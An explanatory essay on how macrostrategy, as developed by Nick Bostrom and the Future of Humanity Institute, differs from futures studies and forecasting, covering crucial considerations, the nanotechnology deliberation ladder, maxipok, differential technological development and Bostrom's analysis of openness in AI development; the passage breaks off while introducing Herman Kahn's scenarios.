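# How macrostrategy differs from futures studies, forecasting, grand strategy and policy analysis

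## What the Future of Humanity Institute meant by macrostrategy

Macrostrategy is the study of how what people do now may affect humanity's long-term future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, named the subject. Several older fields cover related topics. Futures studies and technology foresight explore what the future could be like, forecasters put probabilities on events, grand strategists fit a state's means to its ends, and policy analysts compare a government's options. One way to distinguish macrostrategy from these fields is that it studies whether an intervention (anything an actor could do to change an outcome) helps or harms in the long run, and which interventions should come first. FHI's documents only partly support this view.

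Bostrom, a philosopher with a background in physics, computational neuroscience and logic, founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project. The institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), describes philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists working together on large questions that academic funders tended to avoid. The Oxford school that first funded FHI, with money from James Martin, asked it to scan for long-term, overarching issues and to finish with an answer to "so what?". FHI had about forty staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. The Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who worked there for most of its existence, warns that his report is neither unbiased nor complete.

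### Expected value and the long term

Most of this work rests on expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, usually dominate the sum. They dominate because FHI's researchers mostly took a time-neutral view, on which a person's wellbeing matters equally whenever that person lives. Sandberg identifies this view with longtermism.

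A small example with invented numbers shows how the three fit together. A donor can pay for clinics that will certainly save 1,000 lives, or for a safety programme that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. If the donor counts only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the safety programme saves 800 lives in expectation, so the clinics are the better choice. Now suppose that another 100 billion people will live if humanity survives, and that the donor gives their lives equal weight. The safety programme then saves 10,800 lives in expectation and is the better choice. But suppose it also has an unnoticed side effect that raises the chance of extinction by two in ten million. The net effect is then a loss of 10,800 lives in expectation. The donor had the sign wrong, where "sign" means whether more of something makes the long-term outcome better or worse in expectation.

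Sandberg treats Bostrom's 2003 paper on astronomical waste as a foundation of the field. Bostrom argues in it that safety matters more than speed in settling the wider universe. Each year of delay wastes an enormous quantity of resources, but that is a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would forfeit. The argument depends on adding up value across people and across time, which many would refuse to do. FHI's own researchers debated how to discount the future and how to handle what Sandberg calls the "often troubling" implications of the longtermist view.

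### Two definitions

Sandberg gives Bostrom's definition of macrostrategy, an inquiry into "how long-term outcomes for humanity may be connected to present-day actions", alongside his own, an investigation of "which crucial considerations are shaping what is at stake" for humanity. A crucial consideration is an argument, idea or fact that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort, rather than merely adjust it. Bostrom explained the concept in a 2014 talk, and Sandberg compares finding a crucial consideration to realising that you have been holding the map upside down.

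The definitions overlap, but they would include different work. Bostrom's covers the study of how present actions affect long-term outcomes, by any method. It would include a demographer's model of the world's population in the year 3000 under two fertility policies. Sandberg's describes a search for arguments, which could succeed without estimating any causal effects, for instance by showing that earlier reasoning had ignored the moral importance of some large group of beings. The phrase "at stake" also brings in values, which are not part of Bostrom's definition.

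Sandberg's version has some claim to be the house definition. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) has it in almost the same words, and the Oxford web page of the Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* carries it as a tagline. Bostrom's wording has a close relative outside the institute, in the EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* entry. (The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.)

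Questions about whether an action helps or harms, and which actions should come first, arise from the concept of expected value rather than from either definition. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*, staff described their aim as building the concepts and tools to think systematically about "the long-term expected value of present actions". Bostrom (2016), in *Macrostrategy*, a talk at the Bank of England, discussed the difficulties of maximizing that value, particularly for someone whose goals include a time-neutral concern for others. By this measure, an action helps if it raises expected value and harms if it lowers it, and priorities follow from how much different actions change it.

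### From prediction to crucial considerations

The idea is much older than the name. Bostrom (1997) proposed "a philosophy whose aim is prediction" in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, an essay he wrote as a doctoral student at the London School of Economics. He argued that technology was changing fast and that the hardest questions about where it led were too broad for any one science, so scientists ignored them or left them to politicians and the popular press. His remedy was a new kind of polymath, who would combine a philosopher's training in clear concepts with a working knowledge of many sciences. He also argued that some old philosophical puzzles bore directly on what would happen to the human race.

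One such puzzle in the essay is the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed. It starts with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. Someone who doesn't know which is which draws ball number 7 from the left urn. The chance of that draw was one in ten if the left urn is the small one and one in a million if it is the large one. If the two possibilities were equally likely before the draw, the probability that the left urn is the small one is now about 99.999 per cent. Carter and Leslie replace the balls with human beings in order of birth. A person alive in the 1990s was about the sixty billionth. That rank is much more likely if a hundred billion people will ever live than if many trillions will, so they conclude that an early end to humanity is more probable than it had seemed. Bostrom had once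 thought the argument flawed but was no longer certain. The essay used the example to show that settling a dispute in philosophy and probability theory could change a forecast of human survival.

Bostrom's approach so far resembles forecasting by unusual means, but he wanted the predictions to guide decisions. He thought that making the right decisions as technology accelerated required some idea of what was to come, and he defended the usefulness of prediction again in later work. In the essay, he avoids endorsing particular values. He argues that advice should take the form "if you want A, then the most efficient action is X", and that a policy can be good only for a certain agent in a certain situation with certain goals. The later Bank of England talk kept this conditional form but gave prominence to one goal, the good of people at all times.

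The 1997 essay also raises the possibility that every civilisation humans could bring about from here would eventually reach much the same state. Bostrom noted that we would then be powerless to change the world in the long run. We could still make predictions, but no long-term strategy would be worth having. The word "may" in his later definition allows for this possibility.

FHI's mission statements, which Sandberg collects, show a similar drift from understanding towards choosing. In October 2005 the institute aimed to become humanity's best effort at "understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". By 2007 its researchers also wanted to know how to respond to radical change. In October 2011 their stated goal was to clarify the choices that will shape the long-term future, and at a strategy meeting that year they agreed that FHI was "primarily about improving the future of humanity".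 In 2014 they thought that perhaps "understanding" should be put back. The 2016 mission was to shed light on crucial considerations for humanity's future, and the institute's research questions had to be critically important, unduly neglected, and open to an answer or at least to some useful new insight. In 2017 the institute wrote that it explored "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future".

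The wording of FHI's website is limited evidence of its goals, which Sandberg thinks stayed fairly clear throughout. As early as April 2006, Bostrom wrote that FHI chose questions where new insight would most improve humanity's ability to navigate its future. One of the staff's earliest discussions was about how to set research priorities, and they acted on their conclusions. Much of FHI's first work was on the ethics of human enhancement. The institute largely stopped working on it around 2010, when it still attracted plenty of academic and public interest, because its likely impact looked minor compared with that of catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence.

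According to Sandberg, the word "macrostrategy" emerged only in the later years of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). By 2016 it was the title of a talk by Bostrom and the name of one of FHI's core research areas, alongside technical AI safety, AI strategy and biotechnology safety. The 2017 quarterly update lists the same four areas but calls the last one "biorisk". FHI also advertised a two-year research fellowship in macrostrategy.

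FHI's macrostrategy work was varied. The annual review for 2016 lists the analysis of future technologies, the assessment of existential risks, ethics, reasoning under uncertainty, anthropics (what observers can infer from their own existence) and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why so large a universe shows no trace of other civilisations. Some of this work led directly to priorities. Staff drew up "top funding ideas" for donors who wanted to improve the long-term future and took them to a large foundation, some major donors and a government agency. By the end of the year, they reported that some of the ideas had been taken up. But Sandberg's survey of the macrostrategy strand also includes research on whether societies age, and on how slowly a civilisation can add backups and still survive indefinitely. These questions concern what happens or could happen, and bear only indirectly on present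 choices. The claim that macrostrategy is the field concerned with help, harm and priority therefore fits FHI's stated purpose better than it fits the full list of what FHI produced.

### Who does macrostrategy now

Bostrom still uses the name. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as founder and principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative from 2024. Forethought, a small research group that Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started in mid-2024, calls its subject "AI macrostrategy" and counts FHI among its inspirations. Its subject is narrower than FHI's, since it focuses on how society should handle a possibly rapid transition to superintelligent AI, but the topics still range widely. In the autumn of 2026 it published pieces on whether a first mover could lock everyone else out of outer space and on single points of failure in military AI command.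 According to Forethought's *Careers* page, its researchers try to be very concrete about both what might happen and what to do, so their work combines prediction and advice. The group also mentors newcomers through MATS, a research fellowship programme whose *Forethought* stream is called AI macrostrategy.

Outside these groups, the label is loose. *Macrostrategy research*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, applies it to a "loosely connected set of efforts" with no single agreed name. (80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact.) The efforts include finding important problems that everyone has missed, ranking the known ones, and working out what a good future would look like, so this description includes setting priorities from the start. The review lists eleven organisations where a person might do such work, including some grantmakers, but warns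 that many do not use the word. It also says the work overlaps heavily with what people used to call global priorities research.

80,000 Hours estimates that "probably only dozens of people" do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. This is a guess that no published count supports, and it excludes people who do the work part-time or on subjects unconnected with AI. The second group may be small, since 80,000 Hours also thinks it is increasingly difficult to do serious macrostrategy without some attention to AI. Even with a generous allowance for both groups, the field would be very small.

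### Four questions for telling inquiries apart

A field with few members and an unsettled name is hard to mark off by who belongs to it. Its topics are not much help either, since other people also study AI, pandemics, war and population. It is more useful to put four questions to a piece of work:

1. Whose goal does it serve?
2. What does it produce?
3. What counts as success?
4. How does an error come to light?

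Macrostrategy aims to benefit humanity as a whole, including people who do not exist yet. Those people cannot commission research, so the researchers adopt this goal themselves, whereas a consultant or a general staff would receive one from a client or a government. The reasoning in the 1997 essay does not require this goal, but FHI chose it, and its successors have mostly kept it.

Macrostrategy characteristically produces judgements about whether an intervention raises or lowers long-term expected value, and whether it deserves effort before or after another. Its by-products include concepts, such as existential risk, and a fair number of ordinary forecasts.

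Macrostrategy succeeds if the future goes better than it would have gone without the research. Nobody can observe how it would have gone otherwise, and most of the outcomes lie beyond the lifetimes of today's researchers. Sandberg leaves it to people in the future to judge whether FHI became humanity's best effort at understanding its own prospects. People in the field point to more immediate achievements, which show that the research had influence but don't establish that its judgements were correct. 80,000 Hours credits research of this kind with getting the welfare of AI systems onto the agenda at the AI company Anthropic, and mentions that the UN Secretary-General's office invited the FHI philosopher Toby Ord to advise it on existential risk.

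Errors in macrostrategy usually come to light when someone raises a consideration that the earlier reasoning missed, and the verdict changes. Events seldom reveal them, because the AI systems and political conditions under discussion often do not exist yet, as 80,000 Hours concedes. The same review discusses a case from before the field existed, Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which warned of imminent global famine. 80,000 Hours links the alarm to several governments' population policies, including Indian rules that made water, ration cards and medical care conditional on sterilisation. The fears proved wildly exaggerated, and this was clear within a few decades because Ehrlich had made a near-term prediction. There may never be a comparable test of a judgement that some technology should arrive later for the sake of everyone who will ever live.

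## How macrostrategy decides whether more or less of something is good

Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk to a conference on effective altruism in Oxford, described how someone might work out whether the world needs more or less of something. He called the talk a work in progress and did not number its steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Fix an evaluation standard, the measure of success against which to compare options.
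2. Choose a high-level subgoal that seems to serve the standard, such as more funding for a technology.
3. Search for crucial considerations that would reverse the case for the subgoal.
4. If the standard is too hard to apply directly, replace it with a usable proxy.
5. Pick signposts, which are concrete quantities such as the speed of computer hardware.
6. Judge the sign of each signpost.
7. Ask about leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does compared with the same effort spent elsewhere.

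### The standard and what can overturn a plan

Bostrom illustrated the difference between ordinary and crucial considerations with a walker who has a map and a compass. Ordinary considerations help the walker fine-tune the route or decide how much water to pour away. Discovering that the compass magnet has come loose is a crucial consideration, because the needle could be pointing anywhere and the earlier fine-tuning is now useless. Bostrom also gave a tighter definition for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce. Under this definition, a crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal. The definition works only while the evaluation standard stays fixed. An argument that utilitarianism is false would change that standard, so for such cases he fell back on the looser idea of an argument that overturns a plan.

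The choice of ethical standard can by itself determine whether more of something is good or bad. In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines far more intelligent than people, Bostrom distinguishes an impersonal perspective from a person-affecting one. The impersonal perspective is time-neutral and counts adding happy people to the world as good. The person-affecting perspective counts only people who already exist or who will exist whatever policy is adopted. It gives a strong reason to hurry a technology that might greatly extend life, since people now alive will die while they wait. On an impersonal standard, safety matters more than speed, as Bostrom argues in his paper on astronomical waste. The talk mostly assumes an impersonal standard, and some of its conclusions would change under a person-affecting one.

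### The nanotechnology ladder

A deliberation ladder is a sequence of crucial considerations about one goal, each of which reverses the conclusion drawn from the one before. Bostrom began with a light example, whether to vote. A vote could help the better candidate, but it will almost certainly not decide the election. Yet the result affects millions of people, so even a tiny chance of deciding it may justify voting. However, a close election suggests either that the candidates are about equally good or that voters are bad at telling them apart. Bostrom stopped at the tenth consideration, though the sequence could have continued.

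His more serious example is whether to support extra funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. Parts of the argument come from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. Bostrom's slides call the technology "X-Tech", since the same template would fit others with large benefits and large dangers. The rungs are these:

1. Fund it. Nanotechnology could improve medicine and manufacturing and provide clean energy.
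2. Do not fund it. Armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction, which would pose an existential risk.
3. Fund it. If the technology is possible, somebody will almost certainly develop it sooner or later. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it instead, and the risk will be greater.
4. Do not add funding. The responsible developers are already ahead, so extra money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare for it.
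5. Fund it as heavily as possible. Almost nobody is preparing now, and serious preparation will begin only once a massive project is under way. An early project starts from a lower level of technology and takes longer to finish, which leaves more time for preparation.
6. Oppose extra funding. Superintelligence or ubiquitous surveillance could reduce the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not reduce the dangers from them. It is better if they come first.
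7. Do not oppose extra funding. Opponents would antagonise nanotechnologists and look anti-science to other researchers. A small group has little hope of changing a national budget, but it might persuade friendly scientists to add safeguards.

The slides list an eighth rung, which consists of three dots.

The fourth and fifth rungs both concern time to prepare, but they support opposite conclusions. Suppose a nanotechnology project would take 30 years if launched today and 20 years if launched 15 years from now. Launching today would bring nanotechnology five years sooner, after 30 years instead of 35. An early launch would therefore give people five fewer years of preparation if they prepare throughout, but ten more if they prepare only while a project is running. So the verdict depends on how societies respond to distant dangers, and a government that started preparing before a project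 began would undermine the fifth rung.

*Superintelligence* uses the same argument to introduce what Bostrom calls second-guessing, which is trying to get a better response from people by playing to their biases than by making an honest case. He doesn't endorse it, and he sees a possible moral case for avoiding such tactics altogether.

The last rung differs from the others because it concerns what a small group can achieve and how much trying would harm its relationships. It doesn't address whether the world would be better off with slower progress in nanotechnology. Later in the talk, Bostrom still lists nanotechnology as something he would like to see arrive more slowly, so the seventh rung leaves his judgement from the sixth unchanged. Separating whether slower progress is good from what a small group can do about it makes the ladder look less like endless vacillation, although a new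 consideration could still overturn the sixth rung as well.

Bostrom suggested several reasons why someone who takes the long-term future seriously would keep meeting reversals like these. Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and learned from the results, but nobody has any experience of the distant civilisations a utilitarian cares about. The utilitarian's goal is itself hard to understand, for example if the universe is infinite and one person's actions cannot change the infinite total of good in it. Humanity may also be near a turning point, close enough to see some of what will shape the future but not close enough for the best course to be obvious. Finally, thinkers may have only recently found powerful new tools for exploring these questions, and may not have finished using them.

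### From whether to in what order

The third and sixth rungs depend on Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. *Superintelligence* states that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease. If this is right, refusing to fund a dangerous technology cannot permanently prevent its development.

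Scientists often infer from the conjecture that every technology will arrive if scientific effort continues that blocking research is a futile way to control technology. Bostrom points out that they almost never object to an increase in their own funding on the same grounds, although the extra money would be unnecessary if researchers in other countries will do the work anyway. He argues that control is not futile, because scientific effort might cease, most obviously after an existential catastrophe, and because even if every technology does arrive, funding can still affect when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. The practical question is then mainly which technologies humanity should have first, rather than whether it should have them. Bostrom's policy principle of differential technological development is to speed up technologies that reduce existential risk and slow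 down those that raise it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developing superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe and developing nanotechnology carries a 5 per cent risk. Suppose also that superintelligence, if humanity survives it, removes the risk from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 10 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive both, and the total risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90), or 14.5 per cent. The more dangerous technology should therefore come first. Bostrom reaches this conclusion without numbers, and adds that there could be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it is the riskiest technology of all.

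The calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. If nanotechnology came first and researchers could use the extra time to cut the risk from superintelligence from 10 per cent to 4, the total risk would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.96), or 8.8 per cent, and the preferred order would reverse. Bostrom thought there were "quite strong reasons" to expect the risk from superintelligence to fall over several decades, partly because work on controlling such machines had only recently begun. The completion conjecture is therefore a reason to focus on the order in which technologies arrive, but it doesn't determine which order is better.

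The conjecture also gives no timescale for "eventually". People had wheels and luggage for thousands of years before wheeled suitcases came into use in the 1970s. If a dangerous technology could stay undeveloped for a comparable time, delaying it would differ little from banning it for anyone planning a few generations ahead, and the third rung of the ladder would be much less persuasive.

### A proxy for the standard

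Nobody can add up the consequences of an action over billions of years. Bostrom compared the problem with chess, where the ideal method would be to follow every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. There are far too many sequences, so a chess program looks perhaps a dozen half-moves ahead and then scores the positions it reaches. Bostrom's slides give a typical scoring rule:

score = (c₁ × material) + (c₂ × mobility) + (c₃ × king safety) + (c₄ × centre control) + …

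Each c is a weight for how much a feature matters. Experience shows that having more pieces tends to lead to winning, although it is not itself a win. Economists do something similar when they judge policies by a social welfare function that combines output, employment, equality and the environment.

Bostrom proposed that utilitarians use the rule "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", or maxipok, as a proxy. An OK outcome is one that avoids existential catastrophe, so the rule is to choose the action *a* with the lowest P(existential catastrophe | *a*).

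His argument for the rule starts from the claim that humanity's technological and economic capacity may fluctuate for a while, but is increasingly likely to leave its present range as time passes. It could fall so low that humanity dies out, which is permanent, or rise until humanity reaches technological maturity and spreads through space, after which civilisation would probably last for a very long time. If almost every path ends in one of these two conditions, and a good future in space contains vastly more value than anything else, the chance of reaching that future outweighs most other concerns.

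Maxipok is much easier to use than a sum of all future wellbeing, but it discards information. It ranks a barely acceptable future equal to a wonderful one, and extinction equal to a future of permanent torment. Bostrom acknowledged that someone who feared a hellish outcome might accept slightly more existential risk to make it less likely, and that small but lasting changes in the course of civilisation could matter too. He presented maxipok as a rule of thumb that depends on empirical assumptions.

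The chess comparison also has a weakness. Chess masters, and programs that learn from play, can set the weights by studying many finished games. Nobody has watched even one civilisation reach its end, so macrostrategists can't learn from past outcomes how much cooperation is worth compared with, say, slower progress in weapons.

### What makes a good signpost

The goal of minimising existential risk is still too abstract to settle which grant a donor should make. Bostrom therefore looked for simpler quantities to use as guides, much as chess players use material and mobility to judge a position. His first sketch included wisdom, international cooperation, and faster or slower progress in particular technologies. He thought humanity would eventually want huge amounts of technology, insight and coordination, but might want more insight and coordination before it gets certain technologies.

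A good signpost must be "visible from afar", meaning that people can easily tell whether a given action raises or lowers it. They must also have strong reason to be sure whether more of it is good or bad.

"Maximise expected value" fully meets the demand about sign, since more expected value is better by definition. But it fails the demand for visibility, because it doesn't help a donor work out whether a grant for brain research would raise expected value. Bostrom contrasted this with the number of people in the lecture room, which anyone could count and most people could think of ways to increase, though nobody has much idea whether a fuller room makes the long-term future better. A useful signpost is a compromise between these two, and both its sign and its visibility will usually be somewhat uncertain.

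### The tentative list of signs

Bostrom offered twelve candidates, which he labelled "(very) tentative" in his slides. He expected disagreement, and said his own research group held a range of views on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings in detail into a computer. The reasons in the table come from the talk and from *Superintelligence*.

| Quantity | Is more of it, or faster progress, good? | Main reason |
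|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | No | Brings AI sooner and lets less skilled people build it |
| Whole brain emulation | Probably not | Could lead to a more dangerous kind of AI |
| Biological cognitive enhancement | Yes | Helps people work out how to control AI |
| Artificial intelligence | No | Slightly slower progress leaves more time to prepare |
| Lead of the first AI project over its nearest rival | Yes | Lets the leader slow down to add safety measures |
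| Solutions to the problem of controlling AI | Yes | Reduces the risk from superintelligence directly |
| Effective altruism movement | Yes | Looks good in many ways |
| International peace and cooperation | Yes | Makes it less likely that people will use new technology for war |
| Synthetic biology | Probably not | May pose existential risks, though it could help cognitive enhancement |
| Nanotechnology | No | Could produce new weapons of mass destruction |
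| Economic growth | Undecided | People who have thought hard about it disagree |
| Prevention of small and medium-scale catastrophes | Undecided | Such catastrophes do harm but may prompt better safeguards |

Deciding whether faster cognitive enhancement, for example through genetic selection, would be good takes several steps of reasoning. Smarter people would speed up AI research, which leaves fewer years to learn how to control AI. But if the years are fewer only because everybody is thinking faster, just as much thinking gets done. *Superintelligence* also argues that safety would gain more than AI research as a whole, because controlling AI relies more on foresight and theory, and less on trial and error, than building it does. More capable societies would also be more likely to recognize that AI needs to be controlled.

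Bostrom describes a case in which cognitive enhancement would be bad. Suppose people expect a new weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of ending in existential catastrophe. The best preparation might be for countries to learn to live in peace, which could take generations of experience however clever people are. Cognitive enhancement would then bring the weapon sooner without speeding up the learning. The "yes" in the table therefore assumes that intelligence will help more than experience against the main danger ahead.

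Research on whole brain emulation is not necessarily good, even if emulation is the safest route to machine intelligence. The least safe route might be AI that copies only some features of the brain, with ordinary AI in between. Scientists who study the brain in order to emulate it might learn enough to build the partial copy first, in which case promoting the safest route would have led to the least safe one. Bostrom calls this kind of link, where work on one technology tends to lead to another, a technology coupling.

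One example in the talk is a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list, so that colleagues no longer have to type in every address when they make an announcement. This takes almost no effort and saves everybody time. But the department's main effect on the long-term future might be its contribution to AI. If faster AI is bad, the secretary has probably made the world worse in expectation by making the department more efficient. Bostrom likened this kind of thinking to Nietzsche's unfinished project of revaluing all values.

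The mailing-list argument also needs premises about what the department's staff work on. If some of them work on AI safety, the list helps them too, and whether the list is good or bad overall depends on which kind of work gains more. The effect is also tiny, so even a secretary who accepted every step of the argument would have better uses for an afternoon than dismantling the list. Knowing the sign of an effect is therefore little help in deciding what to do without also considering leverage.

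### From sign to priority

Bostrom thought signs were worth finding even before anyone knew how to act on them. *Superintelligence* concludes that faster hardware progress is probably undesirable, and that its speed seems difficult to influence much. That judgement could still become useful if someone discovered a way to influence hardware progress, or found that its sign was linked to the sign of something easier to change.

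Near the end of the book, Bostrom turns to what people should do and discusses leverage again, under the name "elasticity". A problem is elastic if an extra unit of effort makes a large difference. Bostrom thinks world peace is highly desirable but inelastic, because so many people already work for it against formidable obstacles. He therefore gives it low priority as a cause for a few extra individuals, even though it is one of the more clearly positive items on his list. He recommends two things that he judges to be positive, elastic and urgent. One is strategic analysis, by which he means the search for more crucial considerations. The other is building up a base of capable people and donors who can change direction when new considerations appear.

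These recommendations are unlikely to be badly wrong, because more insight and more capacity would help in most futures. But they postpone the difficult choices, since a donor who follows them pays for research into what to fund. Bostrom concedes that this research has no established methodology.

### A finished example: openness in AI development

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked how marginally more openness would affect the long-term impact of AI, and whether the expected value of those effects was positive or negative. By openness he mainly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely. AI companies were already facing this question. OpenAI had recently launched with openness in its name, and other leading laboratories published much of their work. In a note, Bostrom suggested that the paper's structure might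 help with "other macrostrategic questions", so he evidently counted the question about openness as one.

The short-term effects are the simplest. Making existing software free lets more people use it at little cost. The gain would be small because so much software was already public.

Over the medium term, long enough for new research to reach practical use, openness also changes the incentive to innovate. Companies do research partly because they can profit from keeping the results to themselves, so a rule that forced them to share might reduce investment. But openness also cuts duplicated work and legal costs, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom could not say in general whether such a rule would speed up AI. He thought a single laboratory probably would speed it up by choosing to be more open, especially in theoretical work. He also thought faster progress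 would do more good than harm over this period, largely because of the past benefits of technology and economic growth.

For the long term, he distinguished two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people whom AI makes powerful use it for the common good. Openness could affect both by speeding up AI development, but he gave this little weight because a marginal increase in openness would change the speed only modestly.

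Bostrom gave more weight to competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and the race between them becomes closer. Suppose an AI system needs six months of extra safety work after it is otherwise ready. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would fall behind. The same applies if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe one. But openness also lets outsiders examine a system's safety. Bostrom thought they might help more with safety than with performance, because developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their AI can do and find it easier to deceive themselves about how safe it is.

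On the political problem, openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. It also makes a singleton less likely. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and it could prevent wars and other coordination failures. Bostrom thought that losing that possibility could be catastrophic. It is less clear who would gain influence in an open world, and he sketched a simple model to explain why.

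In the model, building an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. The probability that a lone researcher has a given idea within *y* years is

p = 1 − e^(−ry)

and for a group of *n* researchers it is

q = 1 − e^(−nry).

If each developer works in secret and must find every idea alone, the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the individual. With a rate of 0.01, a period of ten years and a group of ten, the group is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed if the AI needs one idea, and about 290 times as likely if it needs three. Secrecy therefore favours large organisations. If everybody shares their ideas and only the last one is missing, *k* is in effect 1, and small groups have a much better chance. But if the obstacle is computing power rather than ideas, openness favours whoever can buy the most computers. Bostrom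 called the model too simple to be realistic and did not settle which direction this effect goes.

The paper's conclusion depends on the kind of openness. Sharing safety techniques is good, as long as it doesn't give away too much else, and openness about a project's goals and governance is generally welcome. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but might intensify the race. Openness about science and code is desirable in the near term but could make the last stage before advanced AI more dangerous. A laboratory might try to gain the near-term benefits and avoid the later danger by publishing now and closing later, but then nobody could treat its present openness as a reliable promise to share the benefits. The evaluation standard matters here too. Almost 1 per cent of the population dies each year, so someone who cares mostly about people now alive has more reason to welcome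 anything that speeds up AI.

In the terms of the 2014 talk, openness as a whole was a poor signpost because its sign was unclear. Bostrom made progress by breaking it into narrower quantities, some of which had clearer signs. He also had to judge the size of each effect, as when he set aside the effect on speed, and he did so without assigning probabilities. A reader who thought outside scrutiny mattered more than the race could accept all of his considerations and still reach a different conclusion about code. Bostrom described his conclusions as tentative and preliminary.

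### How much Bostrom claims for signs

In the talk, Bostrom recommends thinking about signs "in addition to interventions or causes". Effective altruists already compared causes by leverage, and he agrees that they should, since it is not enough for an action to do some good if another would do much more. But he suggests that people trying to get their bearings might put leverage aside for a while. He does not use the word "macrostrategy" in the talk or say that the search for signs distinguishes one field from another.

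*Superintelligence* makes a stronger case for searching for crucial considerations. Bostrom writes that for many key parameters, "we are radically uncertain even about their sign", and that missing one crucial consideration could make well-meant efforts actively harmful. But neither the talk nor the book's advice on technology strategy and priorities contrasts this work with point prediction, which means forecasting that a particular event will happen, or that a quantity will have a particular value, by a given date.

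Bostrom comes closest to this in a remark about second-guessing. He suggests that we may not need a detailed forecast of the whole future to find an intervention that improves the odds of a good outcome, even though it seems impossible to predict how a message will affect public debate over many years. One could work out the near-term effects carefully and treat everything beyond the "predictability horizon" as a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go either way. The expected end point of a random walk is its starting point, so an action that leaves the world in a better position at the horizon also improves the expected outcome. This works only if later events don't systematically undo or reverse the early gain. Bostrom also mentions predictability horizons in the summary of his 2016 talk.

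The claim that macrostrategists study what helps or harms, while people in other fields study what will happen, is therefore an interpretation of Bostrom's texts taken together. The openness paper supports it, since Bostrom judges openness there without estimating when superintelligence will arrive. But Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile for *The New Yorker*, reports Bostrom's view that the very long-term future may be relatively easy to predict, and his method depends on such predictions. They include the completion conjecture and the claim behind maxipok that humanity will eventually either die out or reach technological maturity. Neither prediction has a date, but if either is false, many of the signs in his list lose their support.

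## Futures studies and technology foresight

*Futures Studies* (Inayatullah, 2013) defines the field as the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures, and of the worldviews and myths behind them. Inayatullah thinks that over about fifty years his colleagues moved from predicting the future to mapping alternative futures, and then to helping people shape the ones they want. Technology foresight is a related but more practical field, in which governments consult experts about which areas of research to support. Like macrostrategy, both fields involve more than studying what will happen.

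### Possible, probable and preferable futures

The three classes in Inayatullah's definition go back to Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, an American research organisation. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) explains that some futurists explore the possible, some analyse the probable and some try to shape the preferable. Futurists working for a coastal city might ask how the sea could affect the city, how it probably will if present trends continue, and what kind of city the residents want to live in.

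Voros adapted a diagram known as the futures cone while working as a foresight analyst at Swinburne University in Australia. The cone starts at the present and widens with time. A single line through the middle is the projected future, in which things carry on as they are. The probable futures, which follow from current trends, surround that line. The plausible futures are further out and fit what people now know about how the world works. Possible futures lie beyond those and may need knowledge that nobody has yet, such as how to build a warp drive. Voros added an outer layer of "preposterous" futures because some people refused to consider certain ideas. Preferable futures, the ones people want, can lie anywhere in the cone.

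For a few years he also included a class for the predicted future, the one somebody claims will happen. He dropped it because it made people less open to other possibilities.

The classes describe present judgements, which people can change by acting. Voros gives the example of the Moon landing, which in 1961 was possible but not yet plausible because nobody knew how to do it. As engineers acquired the knowledge, the landing became plausible and then probable, and it happened in 1969. A forecaster who gave it a low probability in 1961 might have reasoned well from the trends and still missed the effect of President Kennedy's decision to pursue it.

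### Scenarios at Shell

In the late 1940s, Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. According to *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's profile of the planner Pierre Wack in strategy+business, Leo Rosten, one of Kahn's film-industry friends, suggested calling them "scenarios". Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* recounts that Kahn did not believe anyone could predict the future, but thought people could plan for it better with the right tools. By the mid-1960s his method had become unwieldy and produced dozens of forecasts at a time.

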